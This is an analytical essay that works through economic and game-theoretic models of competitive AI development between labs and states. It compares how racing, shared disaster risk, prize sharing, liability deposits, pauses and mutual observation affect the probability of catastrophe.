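| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disaster under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the gap that closes if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Part that closes if the contest goes after the externality | 39% | 20% |
| Average over both orders | 65% | 44% |

In the milder case the hazard externality accounts for more than half of the gap on average.

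### Where the numbers come from, and where they fail

The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies are scenario values, not estimates. They come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation from August 2026. The forecasters offered them "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it is to align AI. They also guessed that a regime of outside risk assessors could lower the 75% to about 40%. Gan uses that guess to set how quickly safety research reduces risk, assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect.

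Gan also assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, then calculates how strongly the prize must depend on speed to make them do so. The 18-month race therefore follows from this assumption and isn't a prediction. Gan uses the model to work out what the contest must be like for labs to race that fast while knowing that each month of delay is worth 8.3%.

Labs might instead race because they think the danger is small. If the probability of disaster at full speed is 10%, the value of a month at the 18-month pace is 0.63%. That is below the 0.75% at which labs would keep going even if the prize were awarded by lottery, so they would go past a 50% research share without any contest. If the probability is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest fits the assumed pace, and just above that level the contest explains very little. If the contest is removed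 first, it accounts for 35% of the gap when the probability of disaster at full speed is 15%, and 58% when it is 20%.

This matters because, as Gan reports, AI researchers in surveys give a median probability of catastrophe of 5% to 10%. Those surveys didn't ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than AI development in general. Still, a lab whose leaders held the typical researcher's view might race ahead regardless of its rivals, and ending the competition would hardly slow it.

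The calibration also fails if the takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes a 50% share an equilibrium. The same total danger is packed into fewer months, so each month spent with a dangerous model adds more risk, while the extra safety knowledge from a month's delay is worth about the same. But when Gan keeps the strength of the contest fixed and shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months, the labs still race, at the highest share the model allows, 95%. With a 36-month takeoff, the results are similar to the original ones, and the common rule stretches the period to 84 months.

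The fit fails in two other cases, where delay adds less safety. In one, a 12-month pause would leave the probability of disaster above about 49%. In the other, more than 79% of the hazard comes from having dangerous models in use rather than from training new ones. If safety knowledge didn't grow at all, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. The case for going slower in this model therefore assumes that people will use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe.

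### How many labs

In Gan's model, two labs spend 11% on capability research and run a 53% risk of disaster. With three labs, spending rises to 50% and the risk to 75%. With four or five, spending reaches the maximum of 95% and the risk is 81%. Each added lab gives the others another rival to take the prize from and lowers the fraction of the total harm that any one lab counts.

These figures assume that the hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard, labs may slow down somewhat as their number grows beyond three. The total risk still rises with each added lab in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five labs.

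*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In its model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for each firm, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

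The same threshold determines whether limiting the firms' resources is wise. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. But when there are few firms, they may spend enough of the extra on safety to lower the risk, so a cap on computing power could backfire. With many firms, extra resources raise the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, or a cautious public project that enters the race, can sometimes help. The public project helps only if it is careful enough to make its private rivals more careful too, since adding a competitor otherwise increases the danger.

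### Publishing everything

Gan finds that a policy under which every lab published its capability findings immediately would remove both the contest and the hazard externality. All the labs would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up every lab equally. If one lab increased its effort, it would produce a third of the benefit and a third of the added danger that would result if every lab did the same. Each lab would therefore face the same tradeoff as under a common rule, and the labs would slow to the same pace as under that rule, with an average research share of 0.06%.

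This doesn't contradict the finding that knowledge of rivals can make a race more dangerous. A lab that learns how capable its rival is can see whether cutting corners would pay. A lab that receives everything its rival has discovered has nothing to catch up with. (Openness may also help rivals to keep a bargain over time, which a model with a single choice can't show.)

Real releases fall far short of this. A lab that delays publication keeps its head start for that long, and a lab can keep its best research private. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out of the model, and presumably people who want to misuse AI. The result is much more useful as a demonstration that the labs race because they can get ahead of each other than as advice to publish.

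### One careful lab, and the White House Accord

A single lab that slows down lowers the risk of disaster, but not by much. If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of disaster falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. Most of it comes from the first lab's own third of the hazard, since the probability would still have fallen to about 61% if its rivals had not slowed at all. A milder limit on one lab achieves about the same proportion. If one lab goes down to 10%, the probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three were held to 10%.

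If one lab shows a little restraint, the size of the prize determines whether its rivals slow down or speed up. With three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what any surviving lab is worth, and speed up if it is less. Gan's baseline is exactly on that boundary, so the rivals there respond only to greater restraint.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. As UChicago Harris describes their results, if a firm can convince its rivals that it will go slowly and invest in safety, they should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. But the commitment has to be credible, and in both models a firm that had promised to go slowly would be tempted to speed up again.

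Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan concludes that the Accord can lower the risk but won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speed as before.

Gan tests the effect of the audits by supposing that they raise the share of computing power every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. The labs then raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking it from their customers, and the probability of disaster falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4.1%. If the audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the probability would fall to 63% at an unchanged pace, but the labs would speed up in response and bring it back up to 66%.

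The claim that the Accord won't slow the race follows almost directly from how Gan models the Accord. The labs choose only their speed, and Gan treats the Accord as a change in safety effort that doesn't restrict that choice. An auditor who could delay a training run until the lab fixed a problem would also affect speed, but the model doesn't include one. The more informative result is that labs offset part of any safety gain by going faster. When safety research becomes more productive, they offset between 26% and 34% of the gain.

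## Why a shared disaster may fail to deter

In Gan's model, each racing lab takes into account a third of the danger it creates, so a greater danger slows the labs down. In David Tan's model, published in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, both sides dread the disaster, but its size has no effect on when the first side deploys its AI.

### Leader and follower

In Tan's model two states can each deploy AGI at a time of their choosing, and the first deployment ends the game. The state that deploys is the leader and the other is the follower. The payoffs depend on five quantities:

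- V is the economic value of a working AGI, which fluctuates at random over time.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe. It rises with the time τ spent on safety research, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate of learning.
- S is the follower's share of V, which Tan expects to be close to zero.
- I is what the leader pays to deploy.
- D is what a disaster costs each side.

The expected payoffs are:

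- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because a loss of control would harm both states, whichever of them deployed. A state that thinks its rival is about to deploy compares the two payoffs, and is indifferent between leading and following when

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I = SπV − (1 − π)D.

Adding (1 − π)D to both sides removes the disaster. What remains is (1 − 2S)πV = I, so the state prefers to go first once V rises above

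I/((1 − 2S)π).

Tan calls this value the preemption threshold and calls the disappearance of D the cancellation effect. The threshold is the same no matter how severe the disaster is.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as the other side fears retaliation. D then appears only in the payoff from striking, so a larger D makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, waiting doesn't protect a country from the other side's accident. The Lowy Institute essay argues that nobody would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but that states in a winner-takes-all race treat the risk of extinction as a "cost of doing business".

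### The suicide region

A state with no rival would deploy only if it expected to gain, which requires V to be above

(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

This is the survival threshold, and it does rise with D. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the suicide region. In this region, a state deploys to avoid coming second even though it expects a net loss from deploying.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. The table gives the payoffs when V is 20.

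| Cost of disaster (D) | Leader | Follower | Gain from going first | Suicide region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | None |
| 100 | −14 | −20 | 6 | V from 12.5 to 37.5 |
| 1,000 | −194 | −200 | 6 | V from 12.5 to 262.5 |

Going first is worth 6 more than coming second in every row. The region widens because D raises the survival threshold but does not change the preemption threshold.

Tan's printed condition for the region to exist contains V and doesn't follow from the two thresholds. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, gives the correct one:

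D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)).

If the follower gets nothing, any positive D is enough. If the follower gets a tenth, D has to be above 6.25 in this example.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms keep racing for much the same reason even when AGI has negative expected value. This may explain why heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions on development. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that these executives' calls for regulation need not be public-spirited, since common rules would relieve each firm of the pressure to keep up.

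### If the rival might wait

The comparison between leader and follower leaves out the case in which nobody deploys. If that case is worth zero, and each side has an even chance of being the leader when both try to deploy, the payoffs to one side with V at 20 and D at 100 are:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | −20 |
| **Deploy** | −14 | −17 |

In the right-hand column, this side's expected loss from disaster is 20 whether it deploys or waits, so the loss cancels out and deploying is better by 3. The same thing happens in Abraham and colleagues' matrix when the rival races. In the left-hand column, this side bears the loss only if it deploys, and waiting is better by 14.

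This is a stag hunt. A side should wait if it thinks its rival is more than about 18% likely to wait. If D is 1,000, that threshold drops to 1.5%. A larger disaster widens the suicide region, as Tan says, but it also makes restraint easier to sustain inside that region.

When V is 50 and D is 100, a side that deploys alone expects to gain 10, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Raising D to 1,000 turns that gain into a loss of 170, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Tan rightly counts this as an extension of the suicide region, but it also makes a mutual promise to wait worth keeping. Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That conclusion is too strong, since in a stag hunt each side needs only assurance that the other will wait.

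This also explains the difference from the RAND result. In the RAND model, both countries can hold back, but Tan's indifference condition compares only leading with following, so somebody always deploys.

There is still a good argument for leaving out the left-hand column. Suppose both sides expect V to reach 50 next year, with D at 100 and the risk still at 20%. The leader would get 10 and the follower −20, so if both plan to deploy on that date, each expects −5. Either could get almost 10 by deploying a day earlier. Its rival, foreseeing this, would deploy a day before that, and so on back to the point where V is 12.5 and leading is no better than following. Each side then gets −20, although both could have had 0 by never deploying. Mutual waiting avoids this outcome only if neither side expects the other to deploy on a particular date.

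Verification could reduce the pressure to race. Tan argues that a state with reliable proof that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time can ignore the race and decide on the merits whether to deploy, even inside the suicide region. But Tan expects the pressure to return when a lagging state learns that the leader is nearly ready, and the lagging state may then rush out an unsafe system.

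A laggard's behavior seems to depend on how hostile and how capable it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait until they understand a technology better. In this model, if the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A highly hostile laggard that is close behind will cut corners. A rival's plans may also respond to one's own, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, so a state that treats its rival's deployment as certain may help cause it.

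### If waiting lowers the risk

In Tan's formula for π, AGI becomes safer with every year of research, but the indifference condition compares a leader and a follower who face the same π at the same moment. It leaves out the possibility that standing aside would allow more years of research before AGI is built.

Suppose λ is 0.2 a year, so another year of research lowers a 20% risk to 16.4%, and suppose a rival will deploy in a year if this side doesn't deploy now. With V at 20, deploying now is worth 6 − 0.2D to this side, and letting the rival deploy in a year is worth −0.164D. Waiting is better if D is above about 165. If D is 1,000, waiting is better by about 30.

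In this choice, a larger disaster makes delay more attractive. When the year is up, the risk cancels out again because each side faces the same danger, and each once more wants to go first. Shared danger can therefore lengthen the wait even if it can't determine who deploys afterward.

Waiting plays a larger role in other models, including Gan's. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that a high enough shared risk rules out perpetual racing. As in strategically zero-sum games, a harm drops out of a player's decision only when that player can't affect it.

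The cost also fails to cancel if the two sides' systems are not equally safe. When the follower gets nothing, the gain from going first becomes

π_self·V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. If a state puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 30%, the premium is 10 when D is 100, enough to cancel the whole cost of deployment, and 100 when D is 1,000. A state with these estimates will want to deploy first however little the AGI is worth, and its eagerness will grow with its fear of the disaster.

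Tan attributes such reasoning to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. All three have justified building powerful AI partly by their rivals' shortcomings, though they can't all be right about being the safest. The formula also implies that a state would be more willing to let its rival win if it thought the rival was more careful. If the two risks are reversed, making the rival's system safer by ten percentage points, a D of 100 raises the value at which the state wants to go first from 12.5 to about 29.

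### Smaller accidents

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, though many people hope that such a "warning shot" would frighten governments into cooperating. Tan's examples include a trading system that sets off a financial collapse and a grid controller that cuts power to hospitals. These disasters might raise each side's estimate of D, but D cancels, and if each side thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, a higher D speeds up the race.

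Even in Tan's model, this holds only when people learn how bad a disaster would be. People can also learn from an accident that disaster is more likely than they thought. π, the probability that a leader's system works, does not cancel, because the leader collects the prize only if the system works. If an accident lowered both sides' estimate of π from 80% to 50%, the preemption threshold in the example would rise from 12.5 to 20. The effect is modest because it comes from the lost prize and not from the harm.

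An accident could have a larger effect by persuading each side that the other now wants to wait. That belief matters a great deal in a stag hunt, but it makes no difference when the rival is certain to deploy. Tan allows one exception, an accident severe enough to make governments change the payoffs.

### Sharing the prize

One way to change them is to make second place worth more. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance to redistribute the profits from AGI. With D at 100 and the other numbers as before, a larger share for the follower has these effects:

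| Follower's share (S) | Each side wants to go first when V is above | The leader expects to gain when V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 46.9 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 45% | 125 | 68.2 |
| 50% | Never | 75 |

The suicide region closes at a share of

S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D),

which is 40% here. Tan derives S* by asking when the preemption threshold reaches the value at which deployment starts to benefit the two sides jointly. Kapelko's condition for the region to exist gives the same share, because at S* the leader and the follower both break even at that value.

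D still cancels out of the preemption threshold. Sharing works by removing the reason to hurry. The required share grows with the danger, rising to 49% when D is 1,000, but always stays below one half. At exactly one half, each side would rather let the other pay for deployment, so both might wait even when AGI was worth having. Tan considers too much delay the better mistake because the loss from it is finite.

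Making success depend less on speed has a similar effect in Gan's model. When a lead in time counts half as much toward winning the prize, the three labs cut the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 8%, and the probability of disaster falls from 75% to 49%.

Profits are easier to divide than power, however. If the prize is military dominance, the loser needs some reason to believe that the winner will honour an agreement to share even when nobody can enforce it.

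### Liability before the disaster

Tan's other remedy puts a cost on the leader alone. If a leader whose AGI proves unsafe owes an extra amount D_private, that amount appears in the leader's payoff and not in the follower's, so it doesn't cancel. With nothing for the follower, the preemption threshold becomes

(I + (1 − π)D_private)/π.

Tan sets D_private at 2D because each of the two sides loses D in a disaster, and the leader would otherwise ignore both losses when deciding whether to go first. In the example, a liability of 200 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, as a 40% share of the prize does. Both sides break even at that threshold if they share the prize, but under liability each still expects to lose 20, and the leader deploys anyway because following is no better. The liability rule makes deployment worthwhile only if one counts the penalty as a gain to whoever receives it.

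Nobody can collect damages after an existential disaster, so Tan proposes requiring developers to post the money before deployment, either through a catastrophe bond or in an account held by an independent custodian. A developer would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed.

This answers the objection, but it doesn't match the formula, which charges the leader only when the AGI is unsafe. The deposit can be much smaller if the developer is certain to lose it. In the example, a deposit of 40 deters as much as a liability of 200 that falls due one time in five. Deterrence then depends on the certificate, because a developer that obtains one keeps its deposit, and the remaining shared risk cancels out as before.

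Tan concedes that no company or state could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, and sees the 2D rule mainly as a guide for severe accidents that people would survive. Smaller deposits would still raise the threshold, but a state that expects total dominance may decide that dominance is worth losing the deposit.

Kapelko objects that Tan's remedies all need an authority that can coerce, and that no such authority exists over states. Kapelko proposes a voluntary broker instead. It would arrange deals in which labs share computing power or data, charge a fee for each deal, and spend the money on safety research. Since the deals would bring AGI closer, the fee has to fund enough safety research to offset the danger they add.

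Kapelko proves that the suicide region then closes in finite time, provided that the safety research doesn't advance AI capabilities too much and that the follower gets some of the value. If the follower gets a tenth of the value and D is 100, the risk has to fall to 1.25% before the region closes. If D is 1,000, it has to fall to 0.125%. If the follower gets nothing, the region closes only if the research removes the risk entirely.

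## When rivals can slow down together

A windfall clause or a liability rule changes what rivals stand to win or lose. If rivals move many times and can see each other's moves, each can also choose to hold back only while the other does.

Abraham and colleagues add this to their RAND game. The two countries now choose between holding back and racing in every round, and AGI arrives in any given round with probability 1 − p. Each country holds back until the other races, then races for good, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. In the RAND example, a country gains 1.6 by racing alone, and c is the shared cost of hurried AGI. Suppose, to keep things simple, that AI earns the countries nothing until AGI arrives. A country that cheats then gains 1.6 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it loses c whichever round AGI arrives in. Holding back is therefore better if

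c > 1.6(1 − p).

When c is 1 and the countries choose only once, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both race. If the game is repeated, the same c is enough to sustain restraint as long as AGI has less than a 62.5% chance of arriving in any one round. Even a c of 0.1 is enough if that chance is below 6.25%. Restraint is easier to sustain if, before AGI arrives, countries earn more from AI by holding back together than by racing together, and harder if a country that races alone profits during that time. Sustaining restraint also requires each country to notice when the other starts to race.

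### A race against a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can each change speed at any moment and see the other's changes. Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability, A, is the sum of its past speeds, so a racing firm gains one unit of capability per unit of time. The frontier is the leading firm's capability.

A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster has some hazard rate, which may grow with the gap. Pausing doesn't end the danger until the threshold catches up with the frontier. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm was ahead.

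Until then, firm i earns profits at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j),

where A_j is its rival's capability and α is larger than β, so both firms' profits rise if they advance together. Development itself costs nothing.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2. Each unit of a firm's own capability multiplies its profits by about 7.4, and each unit of its rival's divides them by about 2.7. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 1, or about 2.7-fold per unit of time. If both pace, advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, their profits grow at half that rate. The firms are very impatient. They discount future profits at a rate of 3, so profit one unit of time away is worth only about 5% as much to them as profit today.

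### Two cutoffs

Suppose first that the firms can't respond to each other. They start level, at the threshold, and each commits once and for all to pacing or racing. The hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. To find a firm's payoff per unit of its current profit, take the discount rate, subtract the growth rate of its profits, add λ if anyone races, and divide 1 by the result:

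- Both pace: 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4
- Both race: 1/(3 − 1 + λ)
- Race alone: 1/(3 − 1.5 + λ)
- Pace alone: 1/(3 − 0 + λ)

Both firms prefer pacing together to racing together if λ is above 0.5. In general, this cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth they give up by slowing down together. But if one firm paces, the other still prefers to race unless λ is above 1. In general, this second cutoff is (1 − g)α, the growth a firm gives up by not running ahead.

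Fudenberg and Koh find the same two cutoffs when the firms can watch and respond to each other, but the cutoffs have different consequences. If the hazard varies with distance, they replace λ with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the varying hazard does.

| Effective hazard | In the example | If the firms choose once | If they can watch and respond |
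|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Deadlock: both race | Racing is an equilibrium, lasting pacing is not |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Prisoner's dilemma: both race | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Stag hunt: both pace or both race | Pacing is an equilibrium, always racing is not |

In the last column, each firm's choice depends only on the two firms' capabilities and the threshold. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. A firm that is ahead chooses its best option, which may be to slow down and let its rival catch up. When the firms are level at the threshold, they advance as the threshold does.

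Below the lower cutoff, a firm that races always gets at least as much as it would if both firms raced. If its rival paces instead, the danger is the same, because the racing firm sets the frontier, and the rival is never ahead. Joint racing is also worth more than joint pacing in this range, so no promise to pace can hold.

Above the upper cutoff, always racing is no longer a firm's best strategy, even against a rival that always races. Suppose a firm at the threshold has a small lead. By pacing for a while, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard. Its rival's progress hurts it equally whether it races or paces. Once the hazard is larger than the lost growth, the firm gains by slowing down until its rival catches up.

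### Why pacing needs no treaty

In the middle region, a firm benefits from restraint because of how its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival, when the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader can slow to the threshold's speed, and its rival then needs 0.2 units of time to catch up.

| What the leader does | What the rival does once level | Leader's payoff |
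|---|---|---|
| Races at once | Never catches up | 0.345 |
| Slows down, then races again | Keeps racing | 0.340 |
| Slows down and keeps pacing | Paces too | 0.370 |

Slowing down is the leader's best choice if the rival will also slow down once it catches up. If the rival will race regardless, the leader would lose its lead and gain only a short period of safety.

Once both firms are pacing, neither needs a contract to continue. Each gets 0.4 by pacing, while a firm that breaks away is soon in a race worth 0.345. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a grim trigger like the one in the RAND game. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this trigger sustains permanent pacing exactly when each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every level of capability. A common interest is enough to sustain pacing here because the other firm responds to cheating immediately, whereas in the one-shot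 RAND game it made a treaty worthwhile but was not enough to make it hold.

Throughout the middle region, joint pacing and joint racing are both equilibria, so two firms that expect each other to race will both race. A public commitment or a meeting of chief executives could therefore matter a lot, even if nobody could enforce what was agreed, because it could change what each firm expects the other to do.

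The danger also has to be large, because these firms care only about profits. Suppose racing together would double both firms' profits every year, and safety moves at half the speed of a racing firm. The firms would then pace only if racing carried at least a 29% chance of disaster per year. That is well above the typical AI researcher's estimate for AI development as a whole. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, firms that also counted the losses to society would pace at lower levels of risk. So would executives who expected a disaster to kill them.

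### When growth is mostly at the rival's expense

The lower cutoff depends on α − β, so it falls as profits become more purely relative. If β rises from 1 to 1.9, each firm's progress almost cancels the other's, so racing together raises both firms' profits at a rate of only 0.1. The lower cutoff drops from 0.5 to 0.05. Slowing down together then sacrifices almost no profit, so even a small shared danger makes pacing worthwhile.

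Two firms that are level in the race each earn a profit that a disaster would take away, so both would lose from a disaster however fiercely they compete. Purely relative payoffs can make a race zero-sum, but here only the contest for profits is relative.

The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, doesn't change when β rises. Fiercer rivalry therefore widens the middle region, from 0.5–1 to 0.05–1 in the example, and the outcome depends more on what the firms expect of each other.

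Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 with β back at 1, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that keeps pace with safety research is then moving almost at full speed. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard grows steadily with the frontier's distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms, because the frontier then moves away from the threshold very slowly.

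### If AI is already ahead of safety

The pacing strategy doesn't always lead to pacing. Level firms above the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, giving up growth while the danger continues. If the wait is too long, they prefer to race on.

With a constant hazard of 0.9, the firms in the example pause only if safety will catch up within about 0.12 units of time. Joint racing would add roughly 13% to their profits in that time. Tripling the hazard extends the longest acceptable wait only to 0.31 units, and if safety would take longer than that to catch up, the firms race until disaster.

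This is a serious limit, since many people who want to slow AI down think it is already well ahead of safety. The limit may be less severe in practice, because the model's threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, while a real pause could free people and computing power for safety research and shorten the wait. More patient firms would also wait longer.

The safest arrangement isn't always the best one for the firms. Fudenberg and Koh show that if both firms are patient enough, they can each earn more by taking turns running ahead of the threshold than by pacing, though doing so risks disaster.

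### Models that rivals can't see

AI companies have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L between developing a model and deploying it. They assume that rivals see a model only when it is deployed, and that it creates neither profit nor danger before then. A firm can therefore race in secret for time L and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond.

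If the lag L is zero, cheating leads immediately to joint racing, which has a payoff of 1/(2 + λ) in the example. As L grows, the payoff from cheating rises towards 1/(1.5 + λ), which is what a firm would get by racing against a rival that never responded. Pacing has a payoff of 0.4, so the longest lag that sustains it, L*, is the lag at which cheating also has a payoff of 0.4. The table gives L* for a constant hazard.

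| Hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing (L*) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

Near the lower cutoff, almost any secrecy destroys the arrangement. At a hazard of 1 or more, secrecy doesn't matter, because racing isn't worth the danger even if no rival ever responds. If the rivals are more patient, with a discount rate of 1.5 instead of 3, the longest lag the arrangement can survive at a hazard of 0.9 rises from 0.61 to 1.4.

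Firms in the middle region can therefore benefit from revealing their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with an outside evaluator that works inside the company, such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). Knowing a rival's capability could increase the danger in one-shot contests, but here a firm can also use that knowledge to respond to its rival.

The OpenAI incident of summer 2026 happened in training and evaluation, which casts doubt on the assumption that an internal model is harmless until it is deployed. If internal models are dangerous, a firm that races in secret risks disaster before it earns anything, so cheating is probably less attractive than the table implies.

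### A pause that gets harder to keep

The lag in that model never changes, so an arrangement that works today works forever. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that an agreement between two countries to pause could weaken over time. Both countries stop capability research during the pause, but their computing power keeps growing. A country that secretly resumes research therefore advances faster the later it starts.

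In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind the leader. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level where the leader stopped. After 24 months of the pause, it would need only 5.74 months. The leader has to detect this breakout and respond within that time, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. The agreement can hold only if the burden of deterring a breakout is no greater than what either country gains from cooperating.

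Under Gan's assumptions about costs and gains, the window must be at least 6.89 months, and it stays that long until month 18.9 of the pause. If both countries verifiably commit to more safety research, the limit moves to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. A follower six months behind in capability but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months at the start of the pause, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

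Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, calls for a five-year pause, longer than any of these limits. The numbers suggest that its inspectors would have to become faster or cheaper during the pause, or that the agreement would have to limit the growth of computing power itself. But they come from a scenario, so they don't show that such a pause would fail. Gan also finds that mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout.

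### Stopping for good

Firms that pace themselves can speed up again at any time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask what happens if a firm that stops can never restart. In their model, each firm advances at full speed until it stops. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so it ends once both firms have stopped. Both go on earning profits from what they have built.

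A firm whose rival has frozen at its present level would carry on as long as its own profits grew at a faster rate than the hazard, and then stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the first point at which two firms at the same level would each stop on this reasoning. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it, will have nothing to gain by going on alone, and will stop too.

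If profits take the same form as before, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, and the hazard doubles every unit of time, both firms stop when the hazard reaches α, or 0.5. They would have done better together by stopping one unit of time earlier, when it reached α − β, or 0.25. Continuing for that extra unit carries a 30% chance of disaster. Seeing each other clearly therefore keeps the firms from racing forever, but they still stop too late.

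Competition for market share can push firms further. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms would stop at a hazard of 0.3 if they split the market evenly regardless of their capabilities. If the more capable firm gets a larger share, they can go on until the hazard reaches 0.8.

### Slow news

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. In the main example, the hazard is a constant 1, so an unchecked race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. The discount rate is 0.1, and α and β are as before. Per unit of current profit, a firm gets:

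- 10 if both stop at once
- 1.18 if both race until disaster
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does

If the average delay before a firm notices that its rival has stopped is longer than 15 units of time, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, because neither firm wants to stop first. Disaster usually comes within a unit or two, so at an average delay of 15, a firm that stops has only about a 6% chance that its rival will notice before disaster strikes. Even that small chance makes stopping as good as racing on, because a safe future is worth so much more than a race.

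With shorter delays, the firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium of this example. They may hesitate, since each would rather stop second and have a slightly larger lead. But a firm that holds out can gain only until it learns that its rival has stopped, so the firms hesitate less when delays are shorter.

### Trust

The firms may also doubt each other's judgement. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops, and they define trust as the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. With an average delay of 2 units of time, the example has three zones.

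| Probability that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | In every equilibrium, both firms race until disaster |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms may all stop at once, or may all race until disaster |
| Above 17.4% | Two rational firms are increasingly unlikely to race until disaster |

If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is rational, the probability that two rational firms both race until disaster is at most 4.4%. So little trust is enough only because in this example the race is very dangerous and the future very valuable. If the race were less dangerous, the firms would need more trust.

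The firms can stop in two ways, so there are two boundaries. Both can stop on the same date, each expecting the other to do so, or one can stop first and hope the other will follow. In this example, stopping first takes more trust.

Faster news makes one of these ways of stopping harder to sustain and the other easier. Suppose each firm gives its rival an 8.3% chance of being rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, stopping together is an equilibrium. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Below 0.56, stopping becomes possible again.

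The trouble arises because each firm is tempted, on the agreed date, to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. When news of a rival's actions travels slowly, a firm would have to race for a long time to get that proof and would probably cause a disaster first, so it does better to take its rival's word. With faster news, checking takes less time and is less risky, so each firm would rather check than stop, and neither ever gets its proof. Stopping first is the better choice only when news is faster still, because a rational rival will see the stop and follow almost at once. Even with instant news, firms never stop if they give each other less than a 4.7% chance of being rational.

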